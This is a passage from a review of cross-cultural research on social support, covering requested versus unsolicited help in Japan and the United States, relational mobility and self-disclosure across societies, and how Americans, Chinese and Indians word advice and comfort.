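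Morling and colleagues expected similar results in Japan and found nearly the reverse. They asked 52 students in Kyoto and 52 in Delaware to describe recent times when someone had done something for them and rate how each felt. The European American students had more positive emotions when they had not asked for the help. Japanese students tended to feel more competent, more willing and closer to the helper when they had asked, although the country differences on these three ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

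The type of help mattered too. A further 133 American and 97 Japanese students rated some of these accounts without knowing they came from two countries. Japanese students thought emotional support would leave them less stressed than practical help or advice. American students expected to feel least stressed by unsolicited practical help or advice. One Japanese student recalled a graduate student who showed him how to use a laboratory machine while he was still working it out himself. He appreciated the help a little, but also found it "a bit of a hindrance".

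Morling and colleagues point out that their participants chose which occasions to describe, so the Japanese students may have picked requests they had felt comfortable making, mostly to friends. Mojaverian and Kim studied a different group, Asian Americans rather than students in Japan. These findings therefore don't show that unsolicited help suits East Asians in general.

### Helpers who wait to be asked

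Anyone who prefers unsolicited help depends on others to offer it. In *Solicitation matters*, Hashimoto, Ohashi and Yamaguchi (2022) asked 118 Japanese and 52 European American students whether they would support a close friend or relative who had been through something very stressful. Most students in both groups said they would if the person had asked for support. If the person had not asked, 88.5 per cent of the European Americans said they would still help, compared with only 33 per cent of the Japanese.

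Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that people in trouble and their friends are both trying to avoid rejection. The person in trouble keeps quiet for fear of being a burden or losing face. A friend notices the silence, worries that help would be unwelcome, and waits. Each may take the other's caution as a sign that they were right to hold back. So the people who would most like others to step in may have friends who are reluctant to.

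The 33 per cent figure probably overstates this reluctance. In a third version of the question, which did not mention whether the person had asked, 88 per cent of the Japanese students said they would help. Students may have taken "did not explicitly ask" as a hint that the person wanted to be left alone. They were also predicting their own behaviour, and most of the Japanese students were men while most of the Americans were women.

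Even when people are reluctant to offer help, much of the help given is unsolicited, because so few people ask for it. In another study by Hashimoto and colleagues, Japanese students recalled a time when someone close to them was under stress, and about 73 per cent said that the person had not asked for support. If, out of 100 such people, all 27 who ask get help and so do a third of the others, then 24 people receive unsolicited help and 49 receive none. Almost half of all the help given is then unsolicited. This calculation is rough, but the accounts collected by Morling and colleagues give similar figures. The students had not requested the help in 56 per cent of the Japanese accounts and 53 per cent of the American ones.

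Unsolicited support seems to be common in Singapore. Lawley and colleagues asked 79 students there and 88 in the United States to go through two recent days and report when they had supported someone. The Singaporeans gave support in 33 per cent of their episodes and the Americans in 24 per cent. On average, only about a quarter of the Singaporeans' support followed a request, compared with about a third of the Americans', but this difference could be due to chance.

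Giving unsolicited support was not linked to more negative feelings in either country. When someone had asked for advice, Americans who gave more of it felt more irritated and embarrassed, while Singaporeans who gave more felt less so. Lawley and colleagues call these results tentative because each student reported only about four occasions of giving support and the researchers ran many analyses. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that the Japanese hesitation extends to other parts of Asia.

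The puzzle may largely come from combining different groups. The preference for unsolicited help is clearest among Asian Americans in California, and the reluctance to offer it is clearest among students in Japan. If Japanese students often find unsolicited practical help intrusive, as the accounts from Kyoto suggest, their friends are sensible to wait to be asked. Asian Americans may have many friends who would step in. The puzzle would remain for a Japanese person who badly needs help but cannot bring themselves to ask.

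### Matching the group or the person

How much someone needs help may explain some of these conflicting results. Morling and colleagues looked into why Japanese students preferred help they had asked for, and found that these students mostly asked when they needed it. On a five-point scale, Japanese students rated their need 1.32 points higher when they had asked than when they had not, compared with 0.49 points for Americans. Controlling for need removed much of the difference between the countries in how willing students felt to accept requested help, and some of the difference in how close they felt to the helper.

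Support also tended to turn out better when students needed it more, especially in Japan. For practical help and advice, each extra point of need was associated with an ending that coders rated 0.30 points more positive in the Japanese accounts and 0.10 points more positive in the American ones. This supports the original matching hypothesis, at least for need, and Morling and colleagues had predicted that need would matter most in Japan. But they used need to explain the results about requests only after their prediction about requests had failed. Students may also decide that they needed help because it turned out well.

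Differences in how much people needed help could also explain why the Japanese and Asian American findings differ. In the experiment by Mojaverian and Kim, everyone faced a hard task and the helper seemed to be good at maths, so unsolicited help was probably useful. In everyday life, people often offer help with something that a person could manage alone. On this account, people welcome unsolicited help when the helper has correctly seen that they are struggling, and find it irritating otherwise. No study described here tests this directly.

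A person may learn more by deciding when to ask for help, even if they feel relieved when someone steps in. In her second study, Mojaverian had 71 Asian American and 52 European American students work with Scratch, a programming tool for beginners. On the first task, some could ask for help, some received it unsolicited and some had none. On a later task, students who had been able to ask produced the most creative and complex work, whatever their background. Mojaverian had predicted that Asian Americans would do better after unsolicited help.

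The evidence for the cultural version of the hypothesis is therefore partial. It is strongest for the claim that asking for support can be stressful for Asians and Asian Americans, and weak for the claim that each group benefits from the form of support it usually uses. Kim and colleagues call for more direct research on matching. A proper test would ask people what kind of support they want, then give some of them that kind and others a different one, with far larger groups than the cortisol experiment had. It could show whether a person's cultural background is a better predictor of what will help them than what they asked for.

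## Relational mobility, or how freely people choose their relationships

Kim and colleagues link people's willingness to ask for help to how freely they can choose their relationships. Researchers can measure this as relational mobility, which is how much freedom and opportunity a society gives people to form new relationships and leave old ones. There is reasonable evidence that relational mobility predicts how much people confide in their friends, but much less evidence that it explains how they seek support or how support affects them.

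### What the scale measures

*Relational mobility predicts social behaviors in 39 countries* (Thomson, Yuki and colleagues, 2018) compares societies with high relational mobility to an open market. People there can look for new friends and partners and leave the ones who disappoint them. Where relational mobility is low, people get most of their friends through circumstance, for example by growing up on the same street. Those friendships are more stable but harder to replace.

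Researchers usually measure relational mobility with a 12-item scale from 2007, which Thomson and colleagues reprint in their *Supplementary Information*. Respondents rate how far they agree, on a six-point scale, with statements about the people around them, such as friends, colleagues and neighbours. Five statements are about meeting people, such as "It is easy for them to meet new people." The other seven are about choosing relationships, such as "If they did not like their current groups, they could leave for better ones." Half of the 12 statements describe low relational mobility, such as having few opportunities to form new friendships, so someone who agrees with everything doesn't get a high score.

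The statements are about other people because the scale is meant to describe a place. An outgoing or wealthy person can make friends almost anywhere, so their own social life is weak evidence of how easy it is to make friends in their town.

Relational mobility also differs from how often relationships actually change. Thomson and colleagues give the example of a friend in the navy who could be posted to another city at any time. Growing closer to this friend won't prevent the posting. But if the friend is free to decide whether to move, a closer friendship might persuade them to stay.

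### Why confiding pays in some places and not in others

The theory treats confiding in someone as a choice with risks and benefits, as *How to win (and lose) friendships across cultures* explains in the psychology magazine In-Mind. Suppose someone has quarrelled with their sister and is deciding whether to tell a friend. In a city where everyone keeps meeting new people, the friend could easily leave for better company, so the friendship needs upkeep. Sharing something this embarrassing shows trust and commitment, which the friend may well return. If the friend is put off, there are other people to befriend. Openly offering help also gives the friend a reason to stay.

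Now suppose the same person lives in a small town, where the friend is also a neighbour and went to school with the sister. This friend is unlikely to leave, so confiding does little to secure the friendship. But if it goes badly, the person may face a disapproving neighbour for years or lose a friend they cannot easily replace, so it is safer to keep quiet and avoid giving offence.

In-Mind illustrates this caution with an experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues, who let people in Japan and the United States choose between a common pen and a rarer one. When people did not know whether others would choose after them, the Japanese participants took the common pen more often than the Americans, even though they preferred the rarer one. Yamagishi and colleagues think the Japanese participants wanted to avoid depriving someone else of it.

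On this view, relationship concerns are a sensible response to friendships that are hard to replace. Under the theory, people in mobile societies also have a reason to speak up, because confiding strengthens a friendship they might otherwise lose. The theory explains less about families, because a sister is hard to replace anywhere. Relational mobility should therefore have more influence on whether the person tells a friend about the quarrel than on whether they tell an aunt.

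### A survey of 39 societies

Most early research on relational mobility compared Japan or Hong Kong with the United States or Canada. To test the theory more widely, Thomson and colleagues surveyed 16,939 people in 39 societies between 2014 and 2016. About half answered questions about their closest friend and the rest about a romantic partner. The researchers recruited them through Facebook advertisements and, instead of paying them, offered feedback on how that relationship compared with those of other respondents.

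The researchers estimated a latent score for each society, an average corrected for measurement error and for people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey states. They set the score for Portugal, which was near the middle, to zero. The table shows some of the scores.

| Society | Relational mobility |
|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.359 |
| Brazil | 0.203 |
| United States | 0.182 |
| United Kingdom | 0.044 |
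| Portugal | 0.000 |
| South Korea | −0.007 |
| Germany | −0.011 |
| Singapore | −0.137 |
| Hong Kong | −0.338 |
| Hungary | −0.387 |
| Japan | −0.414 |

Only about 9 per cent of the variance in individual scores was between societies, so scores varied far more among people within a society than average scores did across societies.

The scores only partly follow the divide between East and West. South Korea is level with Germany and far above Japan, while Hungary is close to Japan. South Korea's position may partly reflect who took part, since its respondents were older than average and mostly men, unlike those in every other society. But if the score is right, low relational mobility explains Korean students' reluctance to seek support less well than it explains Japanese students' reluctance.

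People in societies with higher relational mobility told their closest friend more about themselves (standardised effect .74) and were more willing to help that friend in a personal crisis (.51). Each additional point of relational mobility went with 0.747 points more disclosure on a five-point scale. The United States scored 0.596 points above Japan on relational mobility, so the model predicts that Americans disclose about 0.45 points more than Japanese people.

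Relational mobility accounted for less than 3 per cent of the total variance in disclosure to friends. It accounted for 54 per cent of the variance between societies, but only about 5 per cent of the total variance lay between societies. For help given to friends, it accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the total variance.

The results for romantic partners fit the theory less well. Disclosure to a partner was still higher in more mobile societies (.55), but the effect on help given to a partner was small and could be due to chance (.30, with a standard error of .27). Since partners can leave too, the theory should apply to them at least as much as to friends. The researchers also measured support with a single question, which they asked only half the respondents. The question was about giving help, so it does not show whether people in mobile societies ask for more help.

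Thomson and colleagues also checked whether freedom of choice matters more than actual movement, as the navy example implies. When they replaced relational mobility with figures on moving house or new acquaintances, the links with disclosure and similar behaviour weakened or disappeared. But the figures on moving house covered only 16 countries, so weaker results were likely anyway.

It is less clear why societies differ in relational mobility. Scores were lower in countries that use more of their cereal land for rice (a correlation of −.48), possibly because growing rice in paddies requires neighbours to share labour and irrigation. They were higher in countries with more pasture (.52), where herders have traditionally moved around, and lower where disease, natural disasters and territorial conflict had been greater threats (−.54).

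Milfont, Thomson and Yuki (2020), in *Does relational mobility vary across national regions?*, found that relational mobility scores were uniform across Brazil's states and regions. They take this as a sign of a common national culture. If local ways of life set the level of relational mobility, it should vary within a country this large.

### Japan, the United States and differences within Japan

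The survey of 39 societies shows that disclosure and relational mobility rise together, but gives little evidence about why. Schug, Yuki and Maddux (2010) looked more closely at the reasons in *Relational Mobility Explains Between- and Within-Culture Differences in Self-Disclosure to Close Friends*. In their first study, 74 students in northern Japan and 93 in the American Midwest rated how likely they would be to tell their closest friend five things, including their biggest secret, greatest failure and greatest worry. The students then did the same for their closest family member.

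On a five-point scale of how much they would tell a friend, the Americans averaged 4.15 and the Japanese 3.46. The Americans also saw more relational mobility around them (4.41 against 3.79 on a six-point scale). A mediation analysis suggested that relational mobility accounts for about half of the gap in disclosure. Multiplying the link from country to relational mobility (.49) by the link from relational mobility to disclosure (.29) gives .14, half of the total difference between the countries (.28). The American students also felt closer to their friends, but this did not explain why they would tell them more.

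Relational mobility did not reliably predict disclosure to family in either country. Schug and colleagues had expected this, because people cannot easily swap one family for another. But the Americans were also more willing to confide in their families, and the gap was slightly larger than for friends (3.61 against 2.80). Relational mobility does not explain this gap. This seriously limits its use in explaining support, because relatives are often involved in the troubles people need help with and are often the people who could help.

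If relational mobility matters in itself, and isn't just another difference between Japan and the United States, it should also predict who confides within one country. Schug and colleagues' second study, of 94 Japanese students, found that it did, though weakly. Students who saw more relational mobility around them were more willing to confide in a friend (a correlation of .23), and so were students who had recently made more new friends and acquaintances (.22). Each measure accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in willingness to confide in a friend. Neither was linked to confiding in family.

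The students also rated their reasons for disclosing, including whether telling others about their problems strengthens a relationship. Those who saw more relational mobility agreed more strongly that it does, and this belief accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the link between relational mobility and confiding in a friend. This is the most direct evidence that disclosure is an investment in a relationship. But differences in how outgoing the students were could produce much the same pattern, since outgoing students may meet more people, enjoy conversation more and be more likely to believe it helps friendships.

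The theory is also hard to apply to research on support, because most of that research compares Asian Americans with European Americans. Both groups live in the same society, and often attend the same university, so the relational mobility of the United States as a whole can't explain why they differ. The theory can explain the difference only if their immediate circles differ, or if they see the same surroundings differently. *Associations Between Individual‐ and Group‐Level Relational Mobility and Big Five Personality*, a study of Japanese cities, cites a finding by Zhang and Li that fits this. European Canadians reported higher relational mobility than Asian Canadians and were more likely to confide in close friends.

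### Latin America and the idea of collectivism

The best evidence that relational mobility differs from individualism comes from Latin America, which researchers often class as collectivist. Mexico had the highest relational mobility score of all 39 societies, and Brazil, Colombia and Venezuela all scored above the United States. People there may feel strong obligations to their families and still find it easy to make new friends. If the theory is right, they should also be fairly open with those friends.

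This casts doubt on studies that treat Asian and Latino Americans as one group, as Kim and colleagues did in 2006. The two groups should differ a good deal if relational mobility in their families' countries of origin still shapes how they behave.

Across the 35 countries with data on both, the correlation between relational mobility and individualism was only .23, and it could be due to chance. It rose to .70 when Thomson and colleagues left out Latin America and Hungary. In the remaining countries the two mostly go together, so it is hard to say which explains how people behave. Thomson and colleagues found that relational mobility predicted disclosure, intimacy and trust more consistently than individualism and other cultural measures did. But in their supplement they advise "extreme caution" about this comparison, because the measures overlap so much.

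India would be a particularly useful test because Indian adults had the fewest relationship concerns in the study by Miller and colleagues. If relational mobility in India is low, the theory wrongly predicts that Indians will be cautious. If it is high, India would be another collectivist society with high relational mobility. Thomson and colleagues left India out because only 68 people there completed the survey.

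### Well-being and loneliness

Park, Kim and Young (2022), in *The role of relational mobility in relationship quality and well-being*, found that people tend to be happier in societies where they can choose their relationships more freely. Across 38 societies, relational mobility had a correlation of .63 with the share of people who were thriving by Gallup's measure. Closer and more open relationships accounted for a little over a third of this link. The link remained when the researchers controlled for national income and individualism.

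A survey of 110 American adults gave a similar but weaker result (.37). Overlap between the questions probably contributed to this result, because half of the well-being score came from a scale about having warm and trusting relationships.

Park and colleagues also followed 110 first-year students at two universities near Boston. Students rated relational mobility in October 2019, and between May and July 2020 they reported how much support they received from friends during the pandemic. For each extra point of relational mobility, support from friends they had made at university was about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale. Support from friends they had made earlier did not reliably vary with relational mobility. Students who rated relational mobility higher also reported higher well-being later.

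This is better evidence than a one-off survey because the students rated relational mobility first. It still doesn't show that an open environment produced the support. All the students were at the same two universities, so the differences lay in how they saw their surroundings. A student who finds it easy to make friends may assume that everyone does. Park and colleagues controlled for extraversion, but with only two questions.

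Other results are mixed. Park and colleagues describe an experiment by Yuki and others in which people recalled a long interaction with either a stranger or a relative, to make them think of high or low relational mobility. Those who recalled a stranger were no happier, though thinking about a relative might have cheered people up for other reasons. In a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, relational mobility was associated with higher well-being only among people who wanted to deepen their relationships. Among people who mainly wanted to avoid disagreements, it was associated with lower well-being and more symptoms of depression. People with strong relationship concerns might therefore gain little from living where relational mobility is high.

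The freedom to leave may also have different effects from the freedom to meet people. Heu, Hansen and van Zomeren (2021), in *Resolving the cultural loneliness paradox of choice*, surveyed 981 adults in Finland, Portugal, Poland and Austria. Besides the usual relational mobility scale, they measured relational stability, meaning how strongly people around the respondent expect one another to keep up existing relationships, even difficult ones. In all four countries, people who reported higher relational mobility were less lonely, with correlations between −.18 and −.31. But people who reported weaker expectations of stability were lonelier in Portugal and Austria, with no reliable link in Finland or Poland.

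It may be good to live where people make friends easily but bad to live where they drop each other easily. A single relational mobility score combines the two. Heu and colleagues did not separate them perfectly, because the usual scale includes statements about leaving groups and relationships, but they got similar results when they used only the statements about meeting people.

### How well the theory has held up

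Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, which is its biggest problem. Thomson and colleagues acknowledge that trust and openness could instead cause relational mobility, since people who trust strangers and talk openly make it easier for everyone around them to form new friendships. Schug and colleagues raise the possibility that Americans exaggerate their openness and number of friends because both are more admired in the United States than in Japan.

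The samples are also unusual. In the survey of 39 societies, 86 per cent of respondents were women, and all were Facebook users who had clicked on an advertisement about relationships. Gender made almost no difference to relational mobility scores, so the imbalance may not matter much. Volunteering could matter more, because people interested in friendship may see more opportunities for it. Only 17 per cent of Japan's population used Facebook at the time, compared with 56 per cent of Canada's, so the Japanese respondents may have been less typical of their country.

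Researchers can describe a country by averaging hundreds of people's answers about their society. Those answers are less suitable for comparing individuals, as Schug and colleagues did within Japan and Park and colleagues did in the United States. Two neighbours live in much the same place, so differences in their answers may reflect their personalities, their friends or their mood. Park and colleagues themselves advise caution about using the scale to compare individuals.

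At least one broader prediction has failed. The theory implies that societies with more choice should be more cooperative, because people can leave partners who treat them badly. Claessens and Kyritsis (2022), in *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries*, found no such pattern in two international surveys of altruism, reciprocity, trust and moral judgement. Confiding in a close friend is very different from being generous to strangers, so this does not contradict the results on disclosure, but it is a reason not to extend the theory to every kind of helpful behaviour.

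None of the studies described here tested whether the effects of validating a person's feelings, views or conduct depend on relational mobility. Thomson and colleagues asked about willingness to help, and Schug and colleagues about willingness to confide. Park and colleagues asked students how much support they had received, but not what their friends had said. Park and colleagues note that their findings don't show whether relational mobility changes how people seek or use support, and suggest only that it might explain the cultural differences that Taylor and colleagues found.

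The theory also makes no obvious prediction about validation. A friend who could lose you has a reason to take your side, so agreement might be more common in mobile societies and also less convincing. But people who can easily find other friends risk less by disagreeing. Park and colleagues cite research in which people who saw more relational mobility around them were more likely to express divergent opinions. Where friendships are hard to leave, a challenge might sour the friendship for years, or the friendship might survive because neither person can easily replace it. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the friend says and measure how people respond in both kinds of society.

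## Comfort, advice and disagreement across cultures

Relational mobility may help explain who tells a friend about a family quarrel, but it doesn't explain what the friend says in reply. Japanese people and European Americans differ in how much comfort they give. Americans, Chinese and Indians tend to word the same recommendation differently. There is much less evidence on how friends in these countries disagree with each other.

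### Comfort and practical help in Japan and the United States

In *Culture and social support provision*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2012) asked European American and Japanese participants about their social interactions over the previous 24 hours. The European Americans reported giving emotional support more often than problem-focused support, and the Japanese reported the opposite. In a second study, the researchers asked how people responded when someone close to them faced major stress. European Americans again gave more emotional support, but the Japanese gave equal amounts of both. The Japanese preference for problem-focused support may therefore apply mainly to everyday problems.

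The two groups also seemed to have different motives. European Americans gave more support when they wanted to feel close to the other person or to raise that person's self-esteem. Among the Japanese, only the desire for closeness was linked to giving support.

In *Cultural differences in explicit and implicit support provision and underlying motivations*, Tanaka, Zheng and Ishii (2023) returned to these motives and added two kinds of implicit support. Companionship means spending time with a friend without discussing the problem. Attentiveness means watching over a friend from a slight distance. In their first study, 208 European American and 225 Japanese adults imagined their closest friend facing the worst stress they themselves had recently experienced. In the second, 287 European Americans and 292 Japanese reported how they had helped a close friend. The table shows average ratings on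 a scale from 0 to 6.

| Support given | European Americans, imagined | Japanese, imagined | European Americans, recalled | Japanese, recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 4.20 | 3.07 | 3.49 | 2.97 |
| Practical help and advice | 3.84 | 3.41 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
| Companionship | 3.99 | 3.22 | 3.34 | 2.96 |
| Attentiveness | 3.15 | 3.84 | 2.73 | 3.67 |

The researchers had expected the Japanese to give more of both kinds of implicit support, but they gave less companionship. They gave more attentiveness, as predicted, but that result is hard to interpret because one of the statements measuring it combines caring whether the friend is all right with keeping a little distance until they feel better. A high score could therefore mean tactful concern or just staying away.

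The motives suggest some of each. Japanese participants worried more about hurting the friend by asking about the problem (4.08 against 3.19 in the first study). They also agreed more that they didn't know how to react to a friend in trouble (2.69 against 1.43). Japanese people who felt this way gave less practical help, with correlations of −.41 and −.47 in the two studies. So a Japanese friend who says little about the quarrel may be sparing the user's feelings or may not know what to say.

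Tanaka and colleagues did not replicate the earlier finding about self-esteem. Japanese participants cared less than Americans about raising a friend's self-esteem, but those who did care gave more emotional support, just as Americans did. When the researchers compared Japanese and American participants with equally strong wishes for closeness and for raising the friend's self-esteem, the gap in emotional support fell from 0.80 to 0.17 points in the first study and from 0.55 to about zero in the second. Participants rated their motives after rating their support, though, so some may have chosen motives that fit the support they had reported.

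In a study by Morling and colleagues, Japanese students expected comfort to relieve stress better than practical help or advice would. A person can also want more comfort than their friends usually give, so the evidence above doesn't show that Japanese people want less of it.

### Three ways to give the same advice

The most detailed comparison of advice appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in 2026. The researchers asked 60 adults in each of three countries, the United States, China and India, what someone should say to a friend with a dilemma. In one story, the friend has seen a cousin's husband having an affair and wonders whether to tell the cousin. In the other, the friend dislikes their job and has an offer from a less prestigious employer.

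Coders read the answers in English without knowing which country they came from, and sorted the advice into three styles:

- Autonomous advice suggests a course of action but leaves the decision to the friend, as in "If I were you, I would tell her, but it is your choice".
- Contingent advice offers different options depending on the circumstances, such as whether the cousin already knows.
- Direct advice says what to do, as in "You must tell her immediately".

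The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer, averaged over the two stories. The figures for the three styles are approximate because they were calculated from the differences the researchers reported.

| Content of the answer | Americans | Chinese | Indians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any advice | 94 | 95 | 94 |
| Autonomous advice | 53 | 17 | 12 |
| Contingent advice | 21 | 54 | 12 |
| Direct advice | 20 | 23 | 70 |
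| Emotional support | 31 | 9 | 17 |

Nearly everyone gave advice, but the groups differed in how they gave it. The differences are large, though nearly half of the American and Chinese answers did not use their group's most common style. About one in five American answers was direct. Most answers, even among Americans, contained no emotional support. When emotional support did appear, it was most often alongside autonomous advice. The gap in emotional support between Americans and Indians is uncertain, with a confidence interval from less than 1 to about 27 percentage points.

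Language may explain some of the Indian participants' directness. The American and Chinese participants wrote in their native languages, while the Indian participants wrote in English, which was not their native language. Someone writing in a second language may leave out the phrases that soften advice.

Suppose a friend thinks the user in the family quarrel was unfair to the sister and should contact her first. In the autonomous style, the friend might say, "I can see how much this hurts. If I were you, I'd ring her and take back what I said, because I think it was unfair. But you know her best, and it's up to you." In the contingent style, the friend might say, "I think what you said was unfair, so it's worth taking back. If she's usually calmer after a few days, ring her at the weekend. If she hates talking on the phone, write to her first." In the direct style, the friend might say, "You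 were unfair to her. Ring her tonight, take it back, and then agree who will drive your father on Thursdays."

All three versions contain the same judgement, but in real answers judgement and style may be harder to separate. Chinese participants were less likely than the others to say that they themselves would reveal the affair or change jobs. Some of them may have offered options because they were unsure what was best, rather than to express a firm opinion gently.

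### Which advice people would choose to give

In a second study, 208 Americans, 211 Chinese and 204 Indians read the affair story and chose which advice they would prefer to give from ready-made examples of all three styles. The Indian participants were at a university in Mysore and read the questions in both English and Kannada, which reduces the language problem.

Each group tended to choose its own style. The odds that an American would choose autonomous advice were 9.6 times the odds for the Chinese and Indians combined. This difference held when the researchers accounted for how much participants thought the friend wanted advice or comfort.

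However, the examples differed in more than style. Only the autonomous example opened with comfort ("I understand how you feel"), so some Americans may have chosen it for that reason. The direct example added that they must save the cousin's marriage, a goal not everyone shares. The contingent example suggested telling the cousin only in some circumstances, and then by hinting. Also, the question was about giving advice, so the results don't show which style people would rather receive.

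Participants then rated three possible motives for giving advice: offering many options, taking responsibility for guiding the friend, and making the friend feel capable. The Chinese rated offering options higher than the other groups did. Indians rated responsibility higher than the other groups did, but not higher than they rated the other two motives. Americans rated making the friend feel capable higher than the Chinese did, but not reliably higher than the Indians did.

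To trace these motives back to broader values, the researchers measured family allocentrism (putting family ties ahead of personal independence) and dialectical thinking (here, tolerance for contradictory opinions). On a five-point scale, the Chinese and Indian participants had almost identical allocentrism scores (3.57 and 3.56), well above the American score of 2.81. Yet the Chinese and Indians gave advice very differently, which is strong evidence that collectivism alone does not explain how people give advice.

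The dialectical thinking scale was reliable enough to use in the United States and China, but not in India. Researchers check such scales with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people answer related items consistently, and a value of about .70 is usually acceptable. Alpha was .72 in the United States and .71 in China, but −.43 in India, where agreement with one item often went with disagreement with another meant to measure the same thing. The researchers left India out of this part of the analysis. The Chinese scored higher than Americans on dialectical thinking (4.30 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale), but the results don't show whether Indians think less dialectically than either group.

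The evidence for the proposed explanations is weaker than the evidence for the differences in style. Dialectical thinking and the wish to offer options accounted for only a small part of the gap between Chinese and Americans in choosing contingent advice. Allocentrism and responsibility accounted for little of the Indian preference for direct advice. The researchers had also predicted that independence would make people want to protect a friend's self-esteem, but Americans with stronger family ties cared more about protecting it.

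In a third study, the researchers found the same three styles in storybooks for children aged three to five. American books averaged about four instances of comfort for each story's main problem, while Chinese and Indian books averaged fewer than one. But fitting the stories into these categories took some interpretation. For example, the coders counted it as contingent advice when a bird called the sea near and a donkey called it far. The coders also sometimes knew where a book came from, so this is weaker evidence than the adults' own answers.

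Differences like these could cause trouble between people from different countries. Goyal and Savani (2026) warn in *What to Consider Before Giving Advice on a Global Team* that American, Chinese and Indian employees can interpret the same guidance very differently and lose trust as a result.

### Face and why advice can offend

Advice can offend even when it is right. The usual explanation is that it threatens face, the image of themselves that people want others to accept. The sociologist Erving Goffman developed the idea, and Brown and Levinson (1987) built a theory of politeness on it. They distinguish positive face, the wish for approval, from negative face, the wish to act without interference. Advice can threaten both. "Ring your sister tonight" suggests that the user has handled things badly and also pressures them to act. Disagreement mainly threatens positive face, because it implies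 that the person is wrong.

In Brown and Levinson's theory, how serious a threat to face is depends on the distance between the two people, the listener's power over the speaker, and how much of an imposition the act is in that culture. Speakers have more reason to soften a more serious threat. Autonomous advice protects negative face by leaving the choice open, and the comfort that often comes with it protects positive face. Contingent advice also leaves room to choose, while direct advice does little to soften the threat to either kind of face.

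The order in which a friend offers comfort and advice may matter too. Feng (2014), in *When Should Advice Be Given?*, tested a model in which the friend first offers comfort, then asks about the problem and helps analyse it, and only then gives advice. The comfort shows that the friend still thinks well of the person. The questions let the person show what they already know and have tried, so the advice is less likely to seem condescending or miss the point.

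Feng gave 572 American and 540 Chinese students a transcript of a conversation and asked them to imagine they were having it with a friend. The problem was either a failed exam or a badly paid part-time job. Each problem had 11 versions of the conversation, which either put comfort, questions and advice in different orders or left out one or two of them. Both groups thought the advice was better, and said they would be more likely to follow it, when it came after comfort and questions. Comfort and questions raised the American students' opinion of the advice more than the Chinese students'.

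This seems to conflict with the 2026 study, in which only 9 per cent of Chinese answers contained emotional support. But Feng studied how people respond to advice, while the 2026 study looked at what support they give. Chinese friends may leave out comfort that would make their advice more welcome. Feng also tested only soft, tentative advice, so the results may not apply to the contingent advice that Chinese participants preferred to give.

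*Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, a dissertation on Chinese and American students, found that in both groups advice worked better when the adviser explained why the action would help and how the person could manage it. *Examining Cultural Similarities and Differences in Responses to Advice* (2011) covers 262 American and 319 Chinese students who recalled advice they had received about a personal problem. The content of the advice mattered more than who gave it in both groups. But content had more influence on the American students' intention to follow the advice than on the Chinese students', who were more influenced than the Americans by the adviser's expertise, trustworthiness and likeability.

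Evidence from Russia suggests that advice is less threatening in some places than in others. Chentsova-Dutton and Vaughn (2012) found that Russians give advice more often than Americans and see it as part of being supportive. If people expect a good friend to tell them what to do, a friend who only says "it's up to you" may seem uncaring. Similarly, Tavakoli (2013) reports that Canadians asked for less advice than Iranians and felt more pressured by unsolicited advice.

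Brown and Levinson's theory can explain these results if advice is less of an imposition in Russia or Iran. That is plausible, but the theory is hard to test unless researchers measure how threatening people find advice separately from how they give it. Otherwise, researchers can explain any result afterwards by adjusting the assumed size of the imposition. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes a plan to collect more direct evidence through daily diaries of advice in the United States, China and Russia, and laboratory recordings of friends supporting each other.

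### How much choice people want

If autonomous advice protects people's freedom, it should suit those who value making their own choices. Tripathi, Cervone and Savani (2018), in *Are the Motivational Effects of Autonomy-Supportive Conditions Universal?*, tested whether stressing choice motivates Indians as it does Americans. The researchers asked 106 Indian and 106 European American professionals to volunteer to compare pairs of environmental posters, and told them they could stop at any time. One group read instructions that stressed choice, with phrases such as "if you want" and "you might". Another read that they "should" look carefully and make a sound decision, and a third read neutral instructions.

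Americans worked several times as long when the instructions stressed choice as when they were told what they should do. The reverse was true for Indians. When the instructions stressed choice, all but one of the Americans worked longer than every Indian.

In both countries, participants who read neutral instructions worked about as long as those whose instructions stressed choice. The main effect seems to have come from the firm instructions, which encouraged Indians and discouraged Americans, so the result doesn't quite show that offering choice discourages Indians.

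Differences this large are very unusual in psychology, and the follow-up study found a much weaker split. The researchers asked other people which wording would get volunteers to spend more time on the task. Of 52 Indians, 62 per cent picked the firm instructions, so more than a third picked the "American" wording that stressed choice, as did 85 per cent of 40 Americans. Instructions for an unpaid task are also very different from advice about a sister. An Indian professional may work harder when told exactly what to do and still want to settle a family quarrel in their own way.

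People outside the United States also want to decide for themselves. *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (2025) reports how people in several societies said they would handle six everyday dilemmas. In each society, people most often preferred their own intuition or reasoning to advice. This preference was weaker among people who saw themselves as more interdependent with others.

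But people can want to make the final decision and still be frustrated by a helper who offers no opinion. *Connections on the Line*, a study of a suicide hotline in Hong Kong, describes volunteers who avoided giving advice. One of them, Florence, said that native English speakers liked this, while some Chinese callers became angry and said they might as well talk to a tree hole or a wall. The researchers could not tell whether such expectations were specific to Hong Kong, and Florence's account is only her impression. Still, it is a reason not to treat contingent advice as neutral, since a friend who lays out what to do in each case gives far more direction than one who only listens.

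### Telling a friend they are wrong

There is much less evidence about friends challenging each other than about advice. In the studies by Feng and the 2026 researchers, the friend needing support had a difficult decision or some bad luck, and nobody had to say that this friend had behaved badly. In the quarrel, a friend who thinks the accusation was unfair has to decide whether to say so.

In the 2026 study, which offers the closest evidence, Americans and Chinese tended to keep their true opinions to themselves when they differed from the friend's, while Indians gave the most straightforward advice. *Advice to Advice Givers Revised*, an earlier poster (Wang, 2019), described a similar pattern, in which Chinese and American participants were indirect in different ways and Indians said what they really thought. Both results come from the same line of research and rely on written stories,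 so the poster does little to confirm the later study.

If the pattern is real, it contradicts the stereotype of frank Americans and evasive Asians. Americans may tell their friends more about themselves than Japanese people do, as Schug and colleagues found, and still avoid telling a friend who is wrong that they are wrong. Zhu (2023), in an unpublished master's thesis on the United States and China, notes that Americans are often reluctant to give critical feedback because they expect it to have bad consequences, but adds that it is unclear how this differs between cultures.

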